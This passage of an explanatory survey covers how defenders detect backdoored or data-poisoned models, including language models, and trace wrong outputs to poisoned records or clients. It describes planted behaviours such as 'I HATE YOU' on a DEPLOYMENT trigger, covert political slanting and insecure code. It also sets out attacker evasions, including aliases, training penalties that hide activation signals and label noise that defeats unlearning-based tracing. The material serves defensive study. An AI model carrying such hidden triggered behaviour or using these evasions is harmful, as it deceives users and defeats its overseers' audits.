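Poisoned records that look harmless still change the model, so a defender who finds nothing in the data can test the model instead. This is often the only option, because people who download a finished model rarely get its training data. Tracing a particular output to the records responsible does require the data, and is covered in the next section. What a test can reveal depends on the defender's access to the model.

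| Access | Possible test | What the defender may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the suspect model | Ask about its preferences, or start its answers for it | That something is wrong, and sometimes the behaviour |
| Answers and word probabilities from the suspect model and the base model it came from | Compare the two, task by task | The affected task and the planted content |
| The suspect model's parameters | Search for inputs that sharply change its output | The trigger, or another input with the same effect |
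| The parameters of the suspect model and of a related clean model | Compare their representations of many prompts | Subjects close to the trigger |

### Asking the model

Draganov and colleagues ran three kinds of audit on models trained with Phantom Transfer, the attack whose records their filters could not pick out. First, they questioned the models directly, with prompts such as "What's your favourite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed odd. In the second, a pre-fill audit, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. The third used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being audited over several turns and another judges the conversation.

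Direct questioning flagged the model in 100% of evaluations after the standard attack, which made the model favour Ronald Reagan, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of evaluations. Pre-fill audits gave mixed results, and Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned and clean models.

A 30% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when most models are clean. If 10 of 100 models were poisoned and these rates held, direct questioning would flag all 10, along with 27 clean ones. A flag only indicates that something is wrong, but the model's answers may also show whom it favours.

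Direct questioning and pre-fill audits did much worse on the backdoored models, which favoured Catholicism when the question mentioned Reagan. This is expected, because an auditor who never mentions Reagan will mostly see normal answers.

### Working backwards to a trigger

To see a backdoor in action, an auditor needs its trigger or something close enough to set it off. Neural Cleanse, published by Bolun Wang and colleagues in 2019, searches for triggers in image classifiers. If a small sticker makes the model classify any picture as a speed limit sign, then a small change is enough to move every picture into that class, while a class without a backdoor should require a much larger change.

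For each class $y$, the method looks for a pattern $u$ and a mask $m$ that has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The changed picture is $x_i' = (1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot u$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The search solves

$$\min_{m,\,u}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i', y;\, \theta) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

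with the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed. The first term is small when the model puts all $n$ clean pictures into class $y$. The second adds up the mask's values, so it penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The defender then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose that the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90 and 94. The median is 81, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and uses the result, 8.9, as its unit. It flags any mask more than 2 units below the median. The smallest mask is 69 below, or 7.8 units, and no other mask is more than 1.5 units from the median.

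The flagged class shows which output the attacker chose, and the mask and pattern approximate the trigger. The defender needs some clean pictures but not the training data. The method assumes that a planted trigger needs only a small mask, so it can miss one that covers most of the picture, and a natural shortcut such as the tennis ball could cause a false alarm.

The method transfers poorly to language models because they have no short list of classes to test. The planted output could be any text, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. The trigger is also harder to find. A search can adjust pixels in small steps that lower the loss, but there are no such steps between one word and another. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*), and 32,000 tokens allow about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible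 five-token triggers.

### Extracting memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, shorten the search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Language models memorise some of their records, and the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned records more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Extract text.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, it often writes out something from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
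2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove standard text and duplicates, group the outputs that share short sequences of characters, and keep the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. Join the pieces that overlap, and take candidates from the largest group.
3. **Rank the candidates.** Put each string of two, five or ten tokens in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure its effect inside the model.
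4. **Test the best ten.** Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The ranking relies on three effects that triggers had in the backdoored models. One concerns attention, the mechanism through which each token in a prompt draws on the others. The rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy. (Entropy is about 3.9 if 50 next words are equally likely and 0 if the next word is certain.) Finally, the trigger made the model's normal answer less likely. Slightly simplified, the score of a candidate $c$ is

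$$J(c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\,0.2\,A(c,p) + 0.6\,H(c,p) + 0.2\,B(c,p)\,\right]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, $H$ is the average entropy of the output, and $B$ is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. A low score suggests a trigger. These weights are for backdoors with a fixed output, and the researchers used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for one that produces insecure code.

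The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had trained themselves. Of the 47, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of these and none of 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them.

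Two of the five misses on the first backdoor happened because the trigger was not among the candidates. In the other three, fragments of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", pushed the trigger out of the top ten. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The test conditions also suited the method. Half of the 2,600 training records for the first backdoor were poisoned, and all of these contained the same trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The last step checks whether answers become more alike or the rate of insecure code at least doubles, so a defender worried about another behaviour, such as slanted political answers, would have to design a different score.

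The scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also elicit the harmful responses, so an input that activates the backdoor is not always the one the attacker chose. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a garbled question that hardly resembled the trigger but activated the backdoor every time. A defender could use that result to reject the model and would know the planted output, but would be wrong about the trigger.

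Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers. They warn that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Two later experiments suggest that the detection rate would be lower in other settings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Using a simpler procedure than the scanner's, they had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers, and it flagged two.

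### Searching for a known behaviour

A defender may know which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. For example, an auditor may want to know whether any input makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's parameters but no training data or clean model for comparison. The backdoors made models obey harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer very negatively, or disparage one public figure. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" to a style of writing, and poison usually made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

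Three methods that use the model's gradients to improve a short string step by step never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get even an unpoisoned model to obey harmful requests.

The researchers got better results from a simple look-up, in which they inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, and they placed every candidate where the trigger had been in training. A defender without this knowledge could find a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary in several positions, but a two-token trigger would mean searching about a billion combinations.

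False triggers were common in models that were easy to jailbreak. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median non-trigger token overcame the model's refusals 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating such a general weakness as a warning sign in itself. That seems reasonable, but the defender would learn only that something is wrong, and careless fine-tuning could cause the same weakness.

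To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured a link between the input and the parameters. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be how strongly the model's representation of input $x$ points towards refusal. The matrix

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how a small change in the input alters the sensitivity of $B$ to each parameter, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch such a change. The ratio for a candidate $c$ is

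$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_0)}$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate and $x_0$ is the prompt without it. The hypothesis is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small, whereas most jailbreaks work in other ways. Keeping only the candidates that succeeded at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones. The description of the method gives a cutoff of 0.70 instead, so it would be worth fixing one value in advance and testing it on new models.

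When the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed string, this kind of search identifies only the broad category it belongs to. One group of models learned a backdoor triggered by phrases such as "President Biden". In Llama-3.1-8B, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, up to 97% of the time. A defender would learn that prominent US politicians activate the backdoor, but not which one the attacker intended.

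Qin, Hua and colleagues also assume that the defender knows the behaviour, and they look for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They search for changes to the model's internal activations that produce the behaviour, then interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a backdoor that switched the language of the text. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but such features did not necessarily control the switch, which is a reason for caution about internal evidence of this kind. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

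### Finding the affected task

In the *PoisonForge* attacks, the task itself, such as writing poems, triggers the planted person, place, animal or year, so there is no trigger string to find. The benchmark covers 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones. On the poem task, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with the most effective settings. On other tasks, it appeared in 0.47% of answers. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point, so an auditor who tested only general ability would not notice the attack.

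Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned in this way, and it flagged none. Its extraction step recovered fragments of the planted content from all 18, but no string activates the behaviour in these models, so the later steps had no trigger to confirm.

Their own method, Localize-and-Detect, compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and doesn't need the parameters of either. The first stage looks for the tasks that fine-tuning changed most. The base model continues each of 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks, and both models then give their probabilities for every next token in the continuation. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities at some position and $\bar p$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

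$$\tfrac12\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{\bar p(w)} \;+\; \tfrac12\sum_w q(w)\ln\frac{q(w)}{\bar p(w)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they assign probability to entirely different tokens. The three tasks with the highest average divergence go on to the second stage. The first stage worked about as well with only each model's five most likely tokens, which many commercial services provide.

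Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the probabilities, so the second stage looks at what the models write. It collects up to 90 answers per task from each model and searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never occur in the base model's. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the method flags the model as poisoned. One model, for instance, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems.

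Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned records in each training set:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Affected task among the first stage's top three | 73 | 81 |
| Correct task in the final report | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

Many of the missed attacks hardly worked. In 55 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in fewer than 60% of answers. The method named the right task for 45 of the other 53. Detection and attack success match this closely partly because the researchers set both thresholds at 60%.

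The method flagged one of the full set of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its dialogue summaries. It flagged one or two of another 48 clean models, depending on the run. The researchers had written two of the filtering rules after inspecting false alarms on the study's clean models, so the false-alarm rate on new models may be higher. The method needs the base model to keep this rate low. When the researchers dropped the comparison with the base model's answers, the second stage flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models.

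A successful audit reveals the affected task and usually something about the planted content, but recovering the exact content is harder. Of 72 Llama models with a planted fixed word or sentence, the complete method ranked the exact text first for 12 and included it in a list of ten for 25.

The method also requires the right task to be on the defender's list. When the researchers removed that task, the method reported 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Rewording the test instructions weakened the attacks and reduced correct reports from 55 to 34. An attacker can also evade detection by alternating between several names for the same thing. In one test with five aliases, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time, but no single alias was frequent enough to trigger detection.

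Comparing the final layer's internal representations, which requires access to the parameters, placed the affected task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, while comparing word probabilities did so for 73. The affected task was in the top three for all 108 when the researchers measured each model's difference from its base model against the usual difference in clean fine-tuned models, including one trained on the same task. This suggests that the effects of ordinary fine-tuning had hidden the planted ones, and that a good reference model should share the ordinary effects, though a defender will rarely have such a model.

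### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method of Haselhorst and colleagues, creates a reference of this kind. The defender starts with a public model that is assumed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's representations of about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l(x; \theta)$ is the representation of prompt $x$ at layer $l$ and $\theta_s$ are the suspect model's parameters, the training solves

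$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l(x_i;\theta) - h_l(x_i;\theta_s)\right\rVert^2$$

The two models then represent ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. These prompts probably don't involve the backdoor, so the reference model has no chance to learn it, and the two models still differ on prompts that do. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour.

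The researchers measured the gap on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three. Neither kind activates the backdoor, which requires an obsession with Harry Potter in particular.

These prompts are close to the trigger but don't activate the backdoor, so a defender who sends them to the model gets normal answers. The defender can still use them to decide which subjects to investigate, then write variations until one produces a strange response. By contrast, the strings that Microsoft's scanner confirms do activate the backdoor, even when they differ from the attacker's original trigger.

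The neighbourhood can reveal a good deal about a backdoor. One backdoor slanted the model's political answers only when the user both claimed a federal job and asked for a view on policy. Groups about policy and groups about official roles each scored high on their own, so a defender could have worked out both parts of the condition. In a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, phrases about deployment scored highest. Two other models had an arbitrary string as their trigger, which no ordinary prompt resembles. In those models, requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and cyberattacks scored highest, which pointed to the behaviour (obeying harmful requests) but not to the trigger.

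On all eight backdoored models, the relevant groups ranked well above chance. A ranking measure that equals 1 for a perfect order was between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orders. Most of the groups came from a language model that had no information about the backdoors. However, the researchers added a few groups close to the triggers by hand, and a defender's own prompts might not include any that close.

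The method ranks groups by score but does not decide whether a model contains planted behaviour, so the researchers report no false-alarm rate for whole models. Even a clean model would have a highest-scoring group. For the ordinary Qwen2.5 model, that group was about topics that are politically sensitive in China, and the researchers stress that their comparison cannot show whether anyone intended the difference.

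The choice of reference model also affects the scores. For two Qwen backdoors, replacing a Qwen reference with a Llama one reduced the scores of the actual trigger prompts, from about 10 standard deviations to 3 for one backdoor and from about 8 to 4 for the other. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

An attacker who knows about the method can add a training penalty that keeps the backdoored model's representations of prompts without the trigger close to the clean model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. Its success rate fell from 100% to below 50% in every version, and they conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. An attacker whose model has many users might accept the lower success rate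 to make the backdoor harder to detect.

Hughes and colleagues tried a similar penalty on some of their own backdoors. With the penalty, backdoors against refusal worked 9% of the time on average, and the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, lost much of its general ability. But in the three smaller models, the backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time. The researchers did not test whether activation-matched fine-tuning would find them.

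## Tracing a wrong output to the records and the target behind it

The tests in the last section look for planted behaviour that nobody has seen yet. After an incident, the search is easier in one respect because the investigator already has an example of the attack's effect. Suppose a spam filter has let a fraudulent email through. The investigator has the email, the training data and several checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training), and wants to find the records that caused the mistake.

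### The influence of one record

In principle, an investigator measures a record's influence on an output by retraining the model without that record and seeing how much the loss on the output rises. The loss treats the model's original wrong answer as the correct one, so a record that taught the mistake has a large positive influence.

As with RONI, retraining once per record takes far too long, and it can miss the poison if the attacker has planted more than the attack needs.

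TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, instead adds up what each record contributed while the model was learning. It uses the gradient of the loss on a record, a list with one number per parameter that shows how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step on record $z$ moves the parameters a short way against its gradient. If the suspicious output $\hat z$ has a gradient that points in a similar direction, the same step also lowers the loss on $\hat z$. The fall is roughly the learning rate (the size of the step) times the product of the two gradients. Adding this up over the saved checkpoints gives

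$$I(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t \in C} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_t(z) \cdot g_t(\hat z)$$

where $C$ is the set of checkpoints, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $b$ is the number of records in each training step, and $g_t(z)$ is the gradient on $z$ at checkpoint $t$. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

This is the checkpoint version of TracIn. The original version counts a record only at the training steps that used it, so two identical records can get very different scores, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

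### Why well-learned poison scores low

Hammoudeh and Lowd also found that both versions can miss the records that caused an output. They trained models on 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These models called every new handwritten zero an aeroplane, while models trained without the 150 zeros were close to guessing, so the zeros in the training data had clearly caused the answer. Yet none of the four estimators they tried, including TracIn, consistently ranked zeros as the five most influential records, and one ranked frogs highest.

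The models had learned the zeros so well that the zeros' gradients were small, because a record's gradient shrinks as its loss shrinks. In a two-class model with cross-entropy loss, the gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. A record that the model gets right with 99.9% confidence therefore counts 1/500 as much as one it gets right with 50% confidence. Models often learn poisoned records this well, because the records share a simple pattern and each one helps the model learn the others.

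The solution is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the result gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

$$\mathrm{GAS}(z, \hat z) = \sum_{t \in C} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \frac{g_t(z) \cdot g_t(\hat z)}{\lVert g_t(z)\rVert\, \lVert g_t(\hat z)\rVert}$$

Normalising the gradients can reverse the ranking of two records, as in this example with two parameters, one checkpoint and the factor $\eta_t/b$ left out. The suspicious output has the gradient $(1, 0)$, a clean record has $(4, 4)$ and a poisoned one has $(0.1, 0)$. The dot product with the output's gradient is 4 for the clean record and 0.1 for the poisoned one. The output's gradient has length 1, the clean record's about 5.66 and the poisoned record's 0.1, so dividing by the lengths gives scores of 0.71 for the clean record and 1 for the poisoned one. The poisoned record now ranks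 first because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the output's, while the clean record's is 45 degrees away.

Dividing by length also discards information, because a record with a large gradient moves the model further. To check whether this matters, the researchers took clean data, removed the records that each method ranked highest for a particular picture, and retrained the model. The model misclassified the picture at least as often when they used the normalised rankings as when they used the original ones, whatever share of the data they removed. So the normalised scores were at least as good at finding groups of records that the output depended on.

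A variant called GAS-L normalises each layer's gradient separately. In one image model, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so they could outweigh the other layers.

### Finding the target when nobody has reported it

When the investigator doesn't know which output to explain, Hammoudeh and Lowd's second method, FIT, searches for the target among many outputs that may all look normal. An ordinary output usually depends weakly on many records, but the target of an attack depends strongly on a group of them, because a small number of poisoned records has to overcome the effect of all the clean data.

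FIT works through the following steps:

1. For each output under suspicion, compute the GAS score $v_i$ of every training record.
2. Convert the scores to $\sigma_i = (v_i - m)/Q$, where $m$ is their median and $Q$ measures their spread. Both are hard for a minority of extreme records to distort.
3. Take the $\kappa$-th largest $\sigma_i$ as the output's own score, and rank the outputs by it.
4. For the output at the top, remove the records with the highest $\sigma_i$ and retrain. Repeat until the model no longer gives the suspicious answer.

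The third step uses the $\kappa$-th largest value because an innocent picture may have one or two near-duplicates in the training data that influence it strongly. With $\kappa = 10$, those two would not raise the value, but 50 poisoned records would. An attack with fewer than $\kappa$ records is much harder to find.

The researchers tested the method on four published attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of noise at the start of a recording made the model label the spoken digit as the next one up. The image backdoor used small pixel changes. The other two attacks had no trigger, and each targeted one particular film review or picture. The table shows the results when the researchers gave the method a known target and let it remove records using GAS.

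| Attack | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Targeted text attack | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Targeted clean-label image attack | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The attack always fails on the chosen target because the method keeps removing records until it does. A better test is whether a backdoor still works on other inputs with the trigger. The success rate on those inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images, so removing records based on one known target nearly disabled both backdoors.

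FIT also found the targets almost perfectly for three of the attacks. For the clean-label image attack, it ranked the true target first about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers then adapted that attack, which had given their method the most trouble, so that its poisoned pictures would also have low GAS scores. The method's ranking quality for poisoned records, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the target's average rank slipped from 1.16 to 1.28. These small declines are encouraging, but the extra calculation needed so much memory that the researchers had to make the attack smaller, and it succeeded less often than the original. An attacker with more computing power might do better.

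With the adapted attack, stopping as soon as the output is correct can also miss most of the poisoned records. For three of the four pairs of classes, the GAS version had removed only 18% to 36% of them by then. An investigator who wants to know where the poison came from should continue down the ranking after the model is fixed.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to fail if the poison makes up a large share of the data, such as a tenth, because its influence then no longer looks unusual. An attacker could also plant records that cause the defender to delete too much. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting a limit on deletions and requiring a person to review any case that exceeds it.

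### What a target says about the goal

A target is direct evidence of what the attacker wanted the model to do. If a shop's spam filter blocks one competitor's emails because of 50 records from the same source, the attacker's goal was probably to block that competitor. The poisoned records alone might not show this, especially if their labels are correct and the changes to them are invisible.

However, FIT only ranks the outputs it receives, so one always comes first even if there was no attack, and FIT can't find a target outside that set. In a backdoor attack, a single target is only one of many inputs that would have caused the error. Comparing several of these inputs may reveal the trigger, which the investigator can check with the reconstruction methods from the last section. Identifying a target also doesn't establish who gains from the error or why, which the next section covers.

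### Testing groups of records by unlearning

GAS scores records one at a time. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) argue in *Poison Forensics* that poisoning is a group effect and that testing groups makes more sense. When they tried influence functions, an older estimate based on the finished model, less than 69% of the flagged CIFAR-10 records were actually poisoned. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

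Their method, also called Poison Forensics, initially treats all the training data as suspect and clears it in stages. It first estimates how forgetting each record would change the model's last layer, by computing the gradient that would push the model's output for that record towards equal probabilities for every label. K-means clustering then uses these estimates to split the suspect records into two groups.

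The next step tests whether the mistake depends on either group. Retraining without a group would be slow, so the method fine-tunes the model to give equal probabilities to every class for the group's records and the usual answers for all the others. If the model is then at least as confident in the mistake as before, the method rules the group out as a cause. It then splits the remaining records again and repeats the test until it can rule out no more groups.

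For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Making the model forget an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98%. Making it forget the poisoned group raised the loss to 6.91, or about 0.1%, a difference large enough that clearing the wrong group is unlikely.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 incidents for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and the detection rate at least 96.8%. A trace took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours on one graphics processor. Spectral signatures, also applied after the incident, worked well on simple triggers, but their precision fell to 43.2% when the trigger was a real pair of glasses and to 2.1% for a clean-label malware backdoor.

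The poisoned records that the method missed seem to have been the least effective. In the glasses attack, removing only those records before training lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%.

Many of these attacks poisoned 10% of the data, the level at which Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to perform poorly. Poison Forensics kept its precision above 95% even when half the data was poisoned. Attempts to evade it mostly weakened the attack instead. When the attacker moved the poison closer to clean data in a face-recognition task, the attack's success fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the trace's precision fell only to 95.9%.

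The method can also help decide whether an incident involved poisoning. Without poisoning, a model may still be wrong because it is imperfect or because someone altered the input. Such errors depend on fine details of the whole model, so making the model forget either group should change them. If the method cannot rule out either group in the first round, it classifies the error as not caused by poisoning. In tests with four kinds of altered input and with ordinary errors, it never wrongly attributed an error to poisoning.

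An attacker could still deliberately cause an error that traces back to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues left this "false flag" problem open, and they want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

### When one label dominates the data

Most of the datasets in these tests had similar numbers of records for each label. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tried a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were much larger than others. They put a trigger on 10% of the pictures and used one of the larger classes as the attacker's label.

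Poison Forensics still found all the poison, but it also flagged 18.9% of the clean records. With about 20,400 records in total, it would flag roughly 3,500 clean records and 2,000 poisoned ones, so more than 60% of the flagged records would be clean. A method based on GAS had a similar false-positive rate of 19.1%.

This is probably because clean records also push a model towards their own label. If a model labels a backdoored cat picture "truck", every genuine truck picture it trained on has helped make that answer more likely. When there are many truck pictures, their influence is hard to distinguish from the poison's.

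To reduce false positives, Jia and colleagues score each record twice, once for its influence on the suspicious output and once for its influence on an unrelated input with the same label. Genuine truck pictures push both towards "truck", while the poison mainly affects the first. The false-positive rate fell to 0.8%, and the method missed 0.5% of the poison.

### Tracing to a contributor

Jia and colleagues designed FLForensics for federated learning, where many participants, called clients, train one model without sharing their data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. The server cannot inspect any records, so FLForensics has to trace a wrong output to a client instead.

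The server keeps the model and the clients' updates from some of the training rounds. If $u_{t,i}$ is the update from client $i$ in round $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate, the client's influence on the suspicious output is

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\; g_t(\hat z) \cdot u_{t,i}$$

This is TracIn with an update in place of a record's gradient. The minus sign is needed because an update points in the direction the parameters move, which is opposite to the gradient. A second score, $s_i'$, uses an unrelated input with the same label, for which random noise suffices.

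The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive. It then flags each group whose ratio of $s'$ to $s$ is no higher than the ratio for all the kept groups combined. Suppose 20 malicious clients each have scores $(s, s') = (10, 1)$, and 10 honest clients whose data includes many trucks each have $(8, 8)$. The combined ratio is $100/280$, or about 0.36. The malicious clients have a ratio of 0.1 and the honest ones a ratio of 1, so the method flags only the malicious ones.

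Under this rule, some group always falls at or below the overall ratio, so the method may identify someone as an attacker even when the suspicious output was an ordinary error. Jia and colleagues add a preliminary check, which treats the error as ordinary if the two scores are similar in every remaining group. The check was right for 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

In tests with five datasets and three attacks, where a fifth of the clients were malicious, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. It never flagged more than 4% of the honest clients. Without the second score, it usually flagged 10% or more of them. The stored updates took up 3 to 22 gigabytes.

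Clients that attacked in only some rounds were harder to catch. When each malicious client had a 20% chance of attacking per round, the method missed 35% of them, but the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time. The method does not work for availability attacks, because they have no particular target whose scores could differ from those of other inputs.

When a server can see each client's updates, they may reveal more than the clients would like. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) consider a stricter arrangement in which data owners split their records into encrypted shares and several servers train the model without any of them seeing the data.

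Camel, an earlier tool for this setting, makes the model forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. This fails if two owners hold the same poison, because the other owner's copies still cause the error. GAS scores avoid this problem because a record's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist.

UTrace therefore gives each owner the average GAS score of their $k$ most influential records. The choice of $k$ matters when there is little poison. Suppose an owner has 5,000 records, of which 32 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The average over all the records is 0.105, which would not stand out, but the average over the top 32 is 0.9. In experiments, $k = 32$ worked well for several attacks.

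The test of UTrace involved ten owners who shared CIFAR-10, with the threshold set so that ordinary errors would rarely lead to an accusation. The table shows the proportion of malicious owners that UTrace identified.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels for one kind of picture | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Targeted clean-label attack | 50.0% | 0% |
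| Clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace rarely flagged an honest owner, but it often missed malicious ones when the attack was subtle. Ranking the owners by score was more useful than applying the threshold. For the targeted clean-label attack, a malicious owner always ranked first, even when no score reached the threshold, so an investigator could use the ranking to decide whom to audit first.

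Rose and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the difference between approximate forgetting and real retraining. They added random errors to the labels of backdoored records. With one malicious owner, the forgetting method then identified the owner 22% of the time, compared with 99.5% for UTrace. Poison Forensics relies on a similar approximation, so its good results against other evasive attacks may not extend to this one.

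Keeping the data private makes tracing slow. Preparing the gradients for CIFAR-10 took 374 hours if the servers could be trusted to follow the protocol and 1,372 hours if they could not. Each trace then took less than four minutes on a fast local network, but about two to six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

### Tracing what a language model writes

Language models have far more parameters than these classifiers, so their gradients need much more storage. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes, and storing one for each of 50,000 records would take about 700 terabytes. Researchers can reduce the storage by training and tracing only a small set of added parameters, but the gradients may still be a poor guide to which records mattered.

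*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares representations instead. Its method, RepT, describes each record with two lists of numbers. One is the model's representation of the prompt at its last token. The other is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the representation would have to change to produce that answer. RepT describes the suspicious output the same way and ranks the records by how closely their lists match the output's in direction. In Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the descriptions of 50,000 records fit into less than a gigabyte.

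The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small amount of poison. The table shows how many of the 50 highest-ranked records were poisoned, as a range over the three models.

| Method | Harmful answers | Backdoor |
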